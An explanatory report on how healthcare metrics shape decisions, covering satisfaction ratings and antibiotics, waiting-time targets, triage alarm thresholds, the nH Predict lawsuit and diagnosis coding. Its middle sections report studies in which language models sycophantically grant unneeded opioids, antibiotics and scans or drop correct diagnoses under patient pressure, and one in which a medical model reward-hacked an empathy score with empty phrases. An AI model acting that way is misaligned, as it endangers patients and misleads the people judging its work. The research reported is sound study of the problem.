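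| Five-star ratings after | Martinez, adults | Cleveland Clinic, children | Included Health, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 90% | 93.4% | 97.7% |
| Another drug | 86% | 88.9% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 72% | 80.8% | 92.4% |
| Share of visits with an antibiotic | 66% | 55% | 14.8% |

If prescriptions cause the differences in the table, a doctor who gave antibiotics to 90% of patients and nothing to the rest would get five stars from about 88% of patients on Martinez's platform. A doctor who gave antibiotics to 10% and nothing to the rest would get five stars from about 74%. At Included Health the figures would be 97% and 93%. Kambam and colleagues doubt that differences as small as theirs are meaningful. For patients they may well not be, but for a doctor it depends on how the employer uses the ratings. Where nearly every doctor scores above 90%, four points can separate the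 top of a ranking from the bottom. Visits without a prescription made up 23% of rated visits but received two-thirds of the one-star ratings, so an employer that investigates bad reviews would put more pressure on doctors to prescribe than the averages suggest.

Included Health's results show that doctors can prescribe few antibiotics and still get high ratings. They don't establish that the training was responsible, because the study had no comparison group without it and its patients were seen several years after Martinez's. The study also covered only colds and bronchitis. If a doctor diagnosed the same illness as sinusitis and prescribed an antibiotic, the visit would not have appeared in the data. Kambam and colleagues say they could not check whether this happened.

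Randomised trials give better evidence about cause. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists three that compared an immediate antibiotic with a delayed prescription, which the patient uses only if the illness doesn't improve. In two of them, satisfaction was about the same (96% with a delayed prescription against 94% with an immediate one, and 93% against 96%). In the third, it was lower with a delayed prescription (77% against 91%). But patients in that trial's delayed group were also better informed, in that 46% believed antibiotics work for infections like theirs, against 76% in the immediate group.

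Patients' expectations also seem to affect satisfaction scores. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, US veterans who received an antibiotic were about as satisfied as those who did not, with average scores of 67.7 and 66.9. Those who had expected an antibiotic scored their visits 4.4 points lower than those who had not. A doctor whose patients expect antibiotics may therefore get lower ratings than a colleague who practises the same way but whose patients don't expect them.

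Explanation can also earn a good rating. In the children's study, paediatricians' odds of prescribing an antibiotic were less than half those of other doctors, yet they were more likely to get five stars. But explaining takes time, and in that study visits that ended with an antibiotic were 37 seconds shorter than those that ended with another drug. A service that tracked both visit length and satisfaction, hoping each would reveal harm from chasing the other, could find that the same unneeded prescription improved both. Included Health's data don't show this pattern. Its antibiotic visits were about as long as those with another drug, and visits with no prescription were the shortest.

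### Whether satisfied patients are healthier

Patients' ratings carry information about care. Kambam and colleagues cite a survey of 4,605 hospitals in which patients' perceptions were associated with the quality of hospital care, but they also warn that ratings do not measure quality and sometimes conflict with it. Ratings and safety rise together across hospitals because a ward with enough nurses answers call bells quickly and also notices when a patient is getting worse. Within a single visit, however, refusing a useless drug can lower the rating and spare the patient its side effects. An administrator who sees the link across hospitals and tries to raise ratings by granting requests can raise them without improving care, which is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

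Comparing satisfied and dissatisfied patients can't easily show whether satisfaction improves health. Very ill people may see their doctors more often, know them better and rate them more highly, and they are also more likely to die. High satisfaction would then be associated with high mortality even if it harmed nobody. Bias can run the other way too, because patients who recover well may credit the hospital, and surveys that exclude the dead miss their opinions of their care. Being listened to is valuable whether or not it improves survival, which is a good reason to keep asking patients about it.

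### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. One likely source is training on human judgements. Raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

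A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit. Suppose a patient with a cold asks for an antibiotic, and 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees to it over the one that explains why it won't help. In the standard method, the difference in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds:

reward gap = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty satisfies

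odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(reward gap ÷ β).

If the model originally agreed half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model now agrees 98% of the time even though four raters in ten preferred the refusal. The example exaggerates the effect, because real training stops short of this optimum and rewards many other qualities at once. If the raters were doctors and 60% preferred the refusal, training would favour refusing just as strongly. The result depends on who rates the answers and what they can judge, and patients who can tell whether an answer was kind often can't tell whether it was right.

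*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a public example from outside medicine, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed users' implausible claims after an April 2025 update. A hospital could also push an assistant toward agreeing with patients by tuning it on their thumbs-up ratings. The medical tests below were run on finished models and don't show which part of training made the models agree.

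### Simulated patients who press for scans and drugs

Peng and colleagues tested 19 language models in the role of an emergency doctor. One simulated patient had a migraine with no warning signs and wanted a CT scan. Another had apparently viral sinusitis and wanted antibiotics, and a third had strained his back three days earlier and wanted opioids. Guidelines advise against all three requests. The researchers gave the models the relevant guideline in their instructions and also told them to be helpful and empathetic.

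Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the patient. It used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear of a brain tumour or citing a supposed study, and kept pressing for ten exchanges whatever the doctor said. Five runs of each combination gave 75 encounters per model and 1,425 in total. A panel of three language models then judged by majority vote whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians checked 95 of the conversations and agreed with the panel almost perfectly.

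| Model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 27.2% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rates of giving in varied far more by model (0% to 100%) than by tactic (35.1% to 39.3%). Newer or larger models were not always firmer. GPT-4.1 Nano gave in 9.3% of the time, and the later GPT-5 Mini 46.7%. GPT-5's results are the most useful to a hospital buyer, because a test with only opioids and antibiotics would have found no problem. Peng and colleagues suggest that the harms of an opioid are vivid and immediate, while those of an unneeded scan, such as radiation and false alarms, are diffuse and come later.

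These rates probably overstate how often the same models would give in to real patients, few of whom argue through ten rounds without accepting anything. The models also date from October 2025, and newer ones have replaced many of them. A more serious limitation for triage is that every patient in the test asked for something unnecessary, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, even if it would also refuse a scan to a patient with a brain bleed. The models had instructions to be empathetic, but nobody measured how patients would feel about their refusals, so the results don't show how much refusing lowers satisfaction.

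### Patients who arrive with a diagnosis

Sycophancy can also change a model's assessment of what is wrong with the patient, which affects urgency more directly. A sycophantic triage assistant could under-triage a man with chest pain who insists that it is heartburn, or over-triage one who is worried.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 written cases from a medical exam and published case reports. Each model read the symptoms and ranked its five likeliest diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a mistaken belief about the diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms, so any shift towards that belief was a response to pressure. The researchers varied how wrong the belief was, using a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that doesn't exist.

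On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a plausible alternative. In another 19.5%, they switched from their first choice to a third diagnosis. The table gives results for four of the nine models. Its first and last columns refer to plausible alternatives, and the last covers only the exam cases.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis | Adopted an invented disease | Accuracy lost |
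|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 31.9 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | about 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | about 12 points |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which evidently helped. The last two models are the ones that free users of the most popular chat assistants get. They rarely accepted an invented disease, but each lost about 12 points of accuracy under pressure. Counting only how often a model agreed with the patient would miss much of this loss, because a model can abandon a correct diagnosis without adopting the patient's.

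The type of pressure also mattered. When simulated patients claimed to have a rare disease and a history of being dismissed by doctors, the models adopted their belief 43.0% of the time. The leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations in which the simulated patient only expressed doubt and named no alternative. Doctors have dismissed some real patients with rare diseases, so a model shouldn't ignore patients who report this. But repeating a belief adds no clinical evidence, and a good doctor would respond by asking more questions.

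The written cases contain more medical detail than most patients could supply. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Leaving it on might have made the models less likely to change their answers, or it might just have made them better at justifying the changes. The study measured diagnoses and did not cover how urgently each patient needed care.

Rates like these depend heavily on the test. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials of five models on factual medical questions. Models accepted a false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate for claims raised afterward only from 7.8% to 6.3%. A hospital that gives its assistant guidelines therefore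 can't assume the assistant will stick to them when challenged.

When the model's first answer was correct, users who claimed to be physicians had 2.6 times the odds that laypeople had of getting it changed. This matters for tools that advise staff, because a doctor on a crowded shift who wants to hear that a patient can safely go home may be the user most likely to change the model's answer.

### Whether a warmer model is a less accurate one

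Hospitals have good reasons to want a friendly assistant, and satisfaction scores add another. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of making language models friendlier. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result (GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B). An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that the training set contained 3,667 pairs of messages.

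The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical exam questions and 7.4 points higher on average across the sets. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Emergency departments see many patients who are sad, frightened and mistaken about what is wrong with them.

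Two checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. Three of the models went through the same training with cold, blunt replies, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so a hospital that relied on such tests would probably not notice the problem.

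Retraining isn't always necessary to produce the effect. Errors also rose, though less consistently, when Ibrahim and colleagues just instructed two of the original models to be warm. Any hospital can quickly write such an instruction. When the question included a wrong belief, errors rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

The experiment trained the models on rewritten examples rather than patient ratings, so it doesn't show that rewarding approval makes models warm but inaccurate. All five models are also old by current standards. Warmth doesn't necessarily make every model less firm, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every unneeded scan and drug in the emergency simulation when instructed to be empathetic.

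### Empathy points in Doctor-R1

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, trained a research model of the same name by reinforcement learning in conversations with simulated patients, rewarding it partly for empathy. After each of its turns, another language model scored it from −5 to +5 on eight qualities. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each had a weight of 1, information gathering 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to an expert standard 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each.

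In early training, the model sometimes repeated empathetic phrases that raised its empathy score but conveyed little information. The scores alone would not have revealed this small-scale reward hacking, which the team found by reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day.

The designers' main defence was to let a safety failure override everything else:

- If the safety score is negative, the reward is −1.
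- Otherwise, if the score for reasoning or accuracy is negative, the reward is −0.75.
- Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all eight scores divided by 31, the highest possible sum.

In one published failure, a patient with a month of bronchitis, weight loss and dizziness mentioned taking over-the-counter medicines. Doctor-R1 asked about steam therapy and wheezing but not which medicines the patient was taking. Its reply scored 4 for accuracy and 3 for reasoning, but −2 for safety. A plain weighted sum would have given the reply a reward of about +0.33, and training would have encouraged similar replies, but the override made the reward −1.

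The override does less to deter empty sympathy, because empty sympathy is rarely unsafe. A reply that scored 5 for safety, empathy and humility and 0 for everything else would avoid both penalties and earn 0.32. The weighting makes such a reply unattractive. Another published reply, which scored only 2 for empathy but 3 or 4 for everything else, earned 0.72. The model can still gain a little by adding a kind phrase to a good answer, which is presumably what the designers wanted.

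Lai and colleagues also trained a version without the override, and 1.8% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 0.8% for the full system. On 500 test cases that is about nine responses against four, so the difference could be partly due to chance. The team also judged the responses with its own scoring model, whose rankings agreed only weakly with doctors' rankings in a check on 40 cases. A version trained with no reward for empathy or humility was no safer than the full system, with 1.0% of its responses unsafe. Rewarding a model for kindness may therefore do little harm if the same reward also penalises errors, which the warmth training in the *Nature* experiment did not do.

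A hospital can still reintroduce the problem when it chooses between finished products. On MAQuE, a test with simulated patients, Doctor-R1 scored 93.8 for empathy and 60 for accuracy, while the much larger GPT-5 scored 47.8 and 67. A hospital that chose by patients' ratings would probably prefer Doctor-R1, even though GPT-5's diagnoses were more accurate.

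## How waiting-time and length-of-stay targets change triage and discharge

Satisfaction surveys take weeks to come back, but a hospital knows by the end of a shift how long its patients waited and how many went home. Managers watch these efficiency measures closely, with good reason. If ten patients an hour arrive at an emergency department and stay four hours on average, about 40 are there at any moment. If the average stay drops to three hours, that falls to about 30, and the next patient who arrives short of breath is more likely to find a free room.

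### What the common efficiency measures leave out

Efficiency measures record how soon or how often something happened, but not whether it was the right thing to do, so staff can improve most of them without helping patients.

| Measure | What it records | How it can improve without benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Time to assessment | Minutes from arrival until a clinician first assesses the patient | A brief first look stops the clock, and treatment starts no sooner |
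| Time in the emergency department | Hours from arrival to departure | Staff move the patient to a ward with the tests unfinished |
| Length of stay | Days in hospital | Patients go home too early, or the hospital admits more people who need only one night |
| Discharge before noon | Share of discharged patients who leave by midday | Staff keep a patient who is ready in the afternoon until the next morning |
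| Patients per clinician | Number of patients seen in an hour or a shift | Clinicians pick the easy cases, or hurry the hard ones |

Average length of stay can fall even if nobody goes home sooner. Suppose 100 patients stay five days on average, and the hospital then starts admitting another 25 people with mild illness for one day each. The average drops to 4.2 days (525 days divided by 125 patients). An emergency department trying to clear its rooms produces short admissions like these, so pursuing a waiting-time target can lower the average length of stay without shortening any patient's stay.

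Targets for discharging patients before noon can make stays longer. In Op-Med's *Discharge Before Noon Only Looks Reasonable From a Distance*, a hospital clinician describes a man whose skin infection had cleared and whose ride, medicines and follow-up were all arranged. Staff kept him overnight so that he would count as a morning discharge. On a ward where three of ten patients are ready in the morning, the before-noon rate is 30%. Holding two of the other seven overnight raises it to 50% but takes up two beds for an extra night, when people in the emergency department may be waiting for them. One clinician's account doesn't show how common this is. The clinician also says that some hospitals saw modest improvements from the measure and many saw none.

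### England's four-hour target

England attached much heavier consequences to its waiting-time target. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, from 2004 hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and managers who did badly risked losing their jobs.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the early years, when the government also published a star rating for each hospital organisation. The recorded share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were coming. Government auditors also found evidence that shorter visits had made patients more satisfied.

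Bevan and Hood list five responses to the target that they class as gaming:

- Departures clustered at the four-hour mark.
- Hospitals drafted in extra staff for the period in which the government measured performance.
- They cancelled planned operations in the same period.
- They left patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours.
- They put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, to meet a separate limit on how long patients could wait for a bed after emergency admission.

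Some of these responses do much more harm than others. Bringing in extra staff helps the patients who come that week and misleads only about the rest of the year. Cancelling operations moves the delay to other patients. Holding ambulances outside is probably the most dangerous, because a crew waiting to hand over one patient can't answer the next call. Bevan and Hood cite a fatal case as an example of what such delays can do.

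A cluster of emergency department departures just before a four-hour target is hard to interpret, because waiting times don't show why each patient left when they did. A patient who leaves after three hours and 55 minutes may have done so because staff chased up a blood result that would otherwise have sat unread, or because a doctor admitted her without a diagnosis to meet the target.

Patients' reports suggest that the official figures overstated how many patients left within four hours, but that waits did get shorter. In 2004–05, hospitals recorded 96% of patients as leaving within four hours, while only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Some of the gap could come from patients who misremembered, or who counted time in an ambulance that the hospital did not. Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not estimate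 how much of the improvement was real. They report gaming by 7% to 33% of organisations in the studies they cite, which cover several targets and include cases of falsified waiting lists.

The clearest harm in their account was to patients whom a target did not cover. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, which is probably an undercount.

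Another target affected triage directly by requiring ambulance services to reach 75% of "category A" calls (immediately life-threatening emergencies) within eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that services put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%, far too wide a range for differences in illness to explain. The wording of the category A definition also caused under-triage, because some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases that fit the definition.

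### Fewer deaths despite distorted decisions

Even so, the best evidence on deaths suggests that the four-hour target benefited patients. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the cluster of departures to study the target's effects. Their method, bunching analysis, estimates how waiting times would have been distributed without a target and compares that with the times hospitals recorded. A surplus of departures just before four hours, matched by a shortage just after, indicates which patients the target affected and by how much.

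Patients affected by the NHS four-hour waiting time target spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department. Doctors also treated them more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that deaths within a year fell from 9% to 8.7% of affected patients, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. That is a fall of only about 3%, so the 14% presumably refers to deaths soon after the visit, when the starting rate is much lower. The cost was between £20,000 and £30,000 for each added year of life in full health, roughly what the NHS routinely accepts for a new treatment.

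Either the extra admissions or the shorter waits could have saved these lives. In the working-paper version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) compared groups of patients who differed in how ill they were and how crowded their hospital was. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but not in those with the biggest rise in admissions. They call this strongly suggestive, but caution in a VoxEU article that this part of the analysis is not causal.

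Other research partly supports the explanation. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarises a study of more than five million patients in England, which found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. The patients who wait longest for a bed may also be frailer or harder to place, so delay may not have caused all of those deaths. Open Forum reports that Australia's version of the four-hour target reduced overcrowding at 16 hospitals, but researchers could not determine whether it reduced deaths within 30 days.

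Bevan and Hood list the cluster at four hours as gaming, but it therefore also identifies the patients who benefited. Because fewer of them died, most of the cluster was probably not gaming, even though some doctors admitted patients they would otherwise have sent home. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Bevan and Hood's evidence ends in 2004 and includes few outcomes. Hospitals that held patients in ambulances would have recorded waits that were too short, so the 21-minute figure may be somewhat exaggerated, but the number of people still alive a year later is much harder to exaggerate.

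This target did better than the readmission penalty might lead one to expect because long waits are themselves dangerous. A patient with sepsis gets worse while she goes untreated, and shortening her wait usually means she gets care sooner. A readmission, however, is often the treatment a patient needs, and a hospital can reduce readmissions by providing less care.

The four-hour limit still treats a visit of four hours and five minutes the same as one of eleven hours, a flaw that matters for any software working towards it. If one doctor is free, two patients might be waiting: a man with a sprained wrist who arrived three hours and 40 minutes ago, and a woman with abdominal pain who arrived five hours ago. A queueing system rewarded only for the share of visits under four hours would always put the man first, because seeing him now keeps his visit within the target and the woman's has already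 missed it. CMS's new emergency measure has a similar gap, since a visit that has failed one criterion can't fail again.

This flaw matters more as more patients wait beyond the limit. In 2010 the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, proposed abolishing the target, and the government then relaxed it from 98% to 95%. By the time a later health secretary, Sajid Javid, raised the idea of abolishing it again, major emergency departments had rarely met even the 95% target.

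### Where a triage model's alarm threshold should be

Human triage already mixes medical risk with workload. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency doctors, nurses separate levels 3 to 5 mainly by how many resources they expect the patient to need, and give limited attention to the risk of harm. If a developer used those levels as training labels, the model would learn to predict workload as well as medical risk.

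A model that predicts critical illness directly avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide how high a risk should set off an alarm. Let *p* be a patient's chance of being critically ill, *M* the cost of missing a critical illness, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is worth raising if the expected cost of silence is greater than the expected cost of the alarm:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which simplifies to *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

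Suppose a false alarm takes up 40 minutes of staff time. A hospital that would give 760 minutes to avoid missing one critical illness should set its threshold at 40 ÷ (40 + 760), or 5%. Now suppose a manager counts only staff time, and a missed patient who deteriorates later takes up an extra 120 minutes. The threshold becomes 40 ÷ (40 + 120), or 25%. The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 hypothetical patients.

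| Model's estimate of risk | Patients | Critically ill | Alarm at 5% threshold | Alarm at 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | Yes | No |
| 1% | 900 | 9 | No | No |

Moving the threshold from 5% to 25% prevents 72 false alarms, which saves 48 hours of staff time. The model also misses eight more critically ill patients, who take up an extra 16 hours in total. By the manager's count, the department saves 32 hours, although the model and its AUC have not changed.

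Scenario modelling by Ashour and El-Banna estimated 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. No hospital observed these numbers, but they give some idea of the trade-off in practice. Depending on how the two ranges are paired, avoiding one missed illness means between about one and ten more false alarms. At 40 minutes per false alarm, that is between 47 minutes and almost seven hours of staff time, which few hospitals would openly refuse to spend to catch a critical illness.

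The formula also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that 10% of patients given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. The same review found that studies often reported calibration and performance at particular thresholds incompletely. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI-assisted models had AUCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher. This is encouraging, but an AUC averages over all possible thresholds, and a hospital has to use one. Ashour and El-Banna found that symptom checkers for patients generally favour catching illness over avoiding false alarms. The companies that make them seem to have chosen low thresholds, and they don't have to find rooms for people sent to hospital unnecessarily.

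Limited staffing can be a legitimate reason for a higher alarm threshold. If three nurses face 100 alarms in a shift, they will start ignoring alarms, including the ones that matter. ACEP Now presents it as an advantage that developers can adapt triage algorithms to each department's resources and "operational objectives". But a hospital may raise the threshold to suit its staffing without working out how many more illnesses the alarm will miss.

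Buyers may also see more evidence about efficiency than about missed illness. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) evaluate the economics of AI triage support at several US sites, using a system called TriageGO as their example. At least three of the eight authors, including Levin, work for Danaher, the vendor. Levin and colleagues offer their economic model as a general way to value AI-driven efficiency in emergency departments, and say the lack of such a method can limit adoption. Crowding harms patients, as they point out, so a faster department may well be safer. But a hospital would have to follow its patients, not just measure the financial return from faster care, to learn whether nurses using the tool send fewer people with heart attacks back to the waiting room.

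### nH Predict and the length of nursing-home stays

A triage threshold turns a prediction into an action. According to news reports and a lawsuit, predictions from an algorithm called nH Predict became targets for staff. The algorithm has been used with real patients, but much of what is publicly known about the case comes from parties to a dispute.

Many older Americans go to a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay for daily nursing or rehabilitation. For patients in Medicare Advantage, a private insurer pays for this care and reviews whether it is still necessary. UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, uses its sister company naviHealth for the reviews. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. It uses data from past patients to estimate, among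 other things, how much function a patient will regain, how much help she will need at home and how many days she will stay.

Ars Technica, citing documents obtained by the news outlet STAT, reported that in 2022 naviHealth told its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and that in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1%. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, and one former employee told STAT that she lost her job partly for missing it.

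For a projected stay of 20 days, a margin of one per cent is less than five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to a case manager's average instead of to each patient, one long stay would create pressure to shorten others. A case manager with 20 patients, each projected to stay 20 days, would have a margin of four days across a total of 400. If one patient had a bad fall and needed ten more days, the case manager would miss the target unless other patients left early.

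UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It states in its memorandum that only physicians can refuse coverage for medical reasons, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not deny it. When the lawsuit began, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that it "has no merit".

Even if all of that is true, the tool can influence when a patient loses coverage. According to the same memorandum, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs the facility. At each review, the coordinator either authorises more days or refers the case to a physician, who may end coverage. UnitedHealth adds that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule. But a coordinator under pressure to match the projected stay would have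 a reason to schedule a review just before the projected date and to refer a borderline case. The physician could then decide every case honestly and still end more stays near that date, because more cases would arrive then.

A target like this also makes the prediction look accurate. If the tool projects 17 days for a woman who needs 25, and staff discharge her on day 17 to meet the target, the prediction will look perfect in the records. A model retrained on those records would project 17 days for the next patient like her. Comparing predictions with actual stays is no longer a reliable way to find errors once staff are working to make the two match.

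Three findings suggest that coverage changed after naviHealth took over the reviews, but none isolates the effect of the prediction:

- A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The company and its tool arrived together, so the rise could come from either.
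- ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* describes a peer-reviewed study in which nH Predict reduced coverage of care after hospital by 13%. Patients were about as likely to enter a nursing facility as before, but stays of more than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%, which implies a drop from roughly 13% of stays to 6%.
- Federal inspectors reported in June 2026 that UnitedHealthcare and two other large insurers denied several kinds of care after hospital more often than their peers, and drew attention to naviHealth's role, as Becker's' *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian* reports. Some of those denials were for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict.

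Shorter stays aren't necessarily worse for patients. Stays shortened more in for-profit facilities, which might have been keeping some people longer than they needed. Researchers would have to know how patients fared after discharge to tell whether the extra time had been necessary.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate doesn't settle this either. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned on appeal but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients refused coverage, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 9,980 could be far lower. It could also be high, because frail patients who have just lost coverage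 may be too unwell to appeal.

The estates of two patients filed the lawsuit in November 2023. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the insurer wrongly denied care by using AI "in place of real medical professionals".

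In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealthcare because Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so even a win for the patients might not establish whether the predictions were accurate. The plaintiffs had faced costs of up to $70,000 for continuing care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

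*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories. The judge reasoned that older records could show how employees' incentives and performance reviews changed once the tool was in use. That information is the most relevant to the reported 1% target.

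In August, UnitedHealth Group called the central allegation false in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) and noted that lawyers had not yet questioned any witnesses under oath about the facts. On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected patients, and a trial-ready date of around December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the docket kept by Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on September 18. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions.

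## How record keeping and diagnosis coding change the score

A hospital's readmission score can change even when nothing different happens to its patients, because the number of readmissions CMS expects depends on the illnesses in the hospital's records.

### How a recorded diagnosis becomes expected risk

Hospitals record each patient's illnesses as standard diagnosis codes on the payment claims they send to Medicare. According to *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims*, CMS adjusts for risk using diagnoses from the index stay and from claims in the 12 months before it. A diagnosis from a clinic visit in March can therefore affect how CMS judges an admission in August. CMS ignores a diagnosis from the index stay if the illness could be a complication of the care, since a hospital would otherwise get credit for infections it had caused.

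Suppose a hospital has a predicted readmission rate of 20% and an expected rate of 18%, so its excess readmission ratio is 1.11. It then records its patients' long-standing illnesses more fully, which raises the expected rate to 19.5%. The predicted rate stays near 20% because it depends on the readmissions that actually happened, so the ratio drops to 1.03 although care hasn't changed. If the hospital received $6 million for heart failure stays and its peer group's median ratio was 1, the payments that CMS counts as excess would fall from about $667,000 to $154,000.

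Fuller coding helps a hospital only if it codes more than others do. CMS refits its model on national data, so expected readmissions across all hospitals roughly equal the actual total. If every hospital recorded more illness in the same proportion, and patients came back as often as before, each recorded illness would carry less weight in the new model and this hospital's expected rate would return to 18%. If every hospital except this one recorded more, its expected rate would drop to about 16.6% (18% × 18 ÷ 19.5) and its ratio would rise to 1.20, so a hospital that keeps accurate records can lose money because of its competitors' coding.

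### The 2011 change to Medicare claims

The best evidence that coding can change the national readmission rate dates from years before AI scribes were common. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* summarises a 2018 study by Andrew Ibrahim, of the university's surgery department, and colleagues. They examined 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014, and attributed 63% of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions to higher recorded severity and the rest to fewer patients coming back. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals subject to the HRRP and by 20% at control hospitals.

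The Michigan team said it was hard to know whether that difference arose because hospitals had exaggerated illness or because their patients really were sicker. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) found a more mundane explanation in the format of electronic claims. Until 2011, a claim had room for only nine or ten diagnoses. A new format, which CMS encouraged hospitals to use from January 2011, had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed, so hospitals seem to have added diagnoses mainly where the old limit had stopped them.

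To measure the effect, Ody and colleagues calculated risk-adjusted readmission rates twice for the three conditions that the HRRP first targeted. One version used every diagnosis in the previous year's claims, and the other ignored any beyond the ninth on each claim. The two sets of rates matched almost exactly until December 2010 and then diverged.

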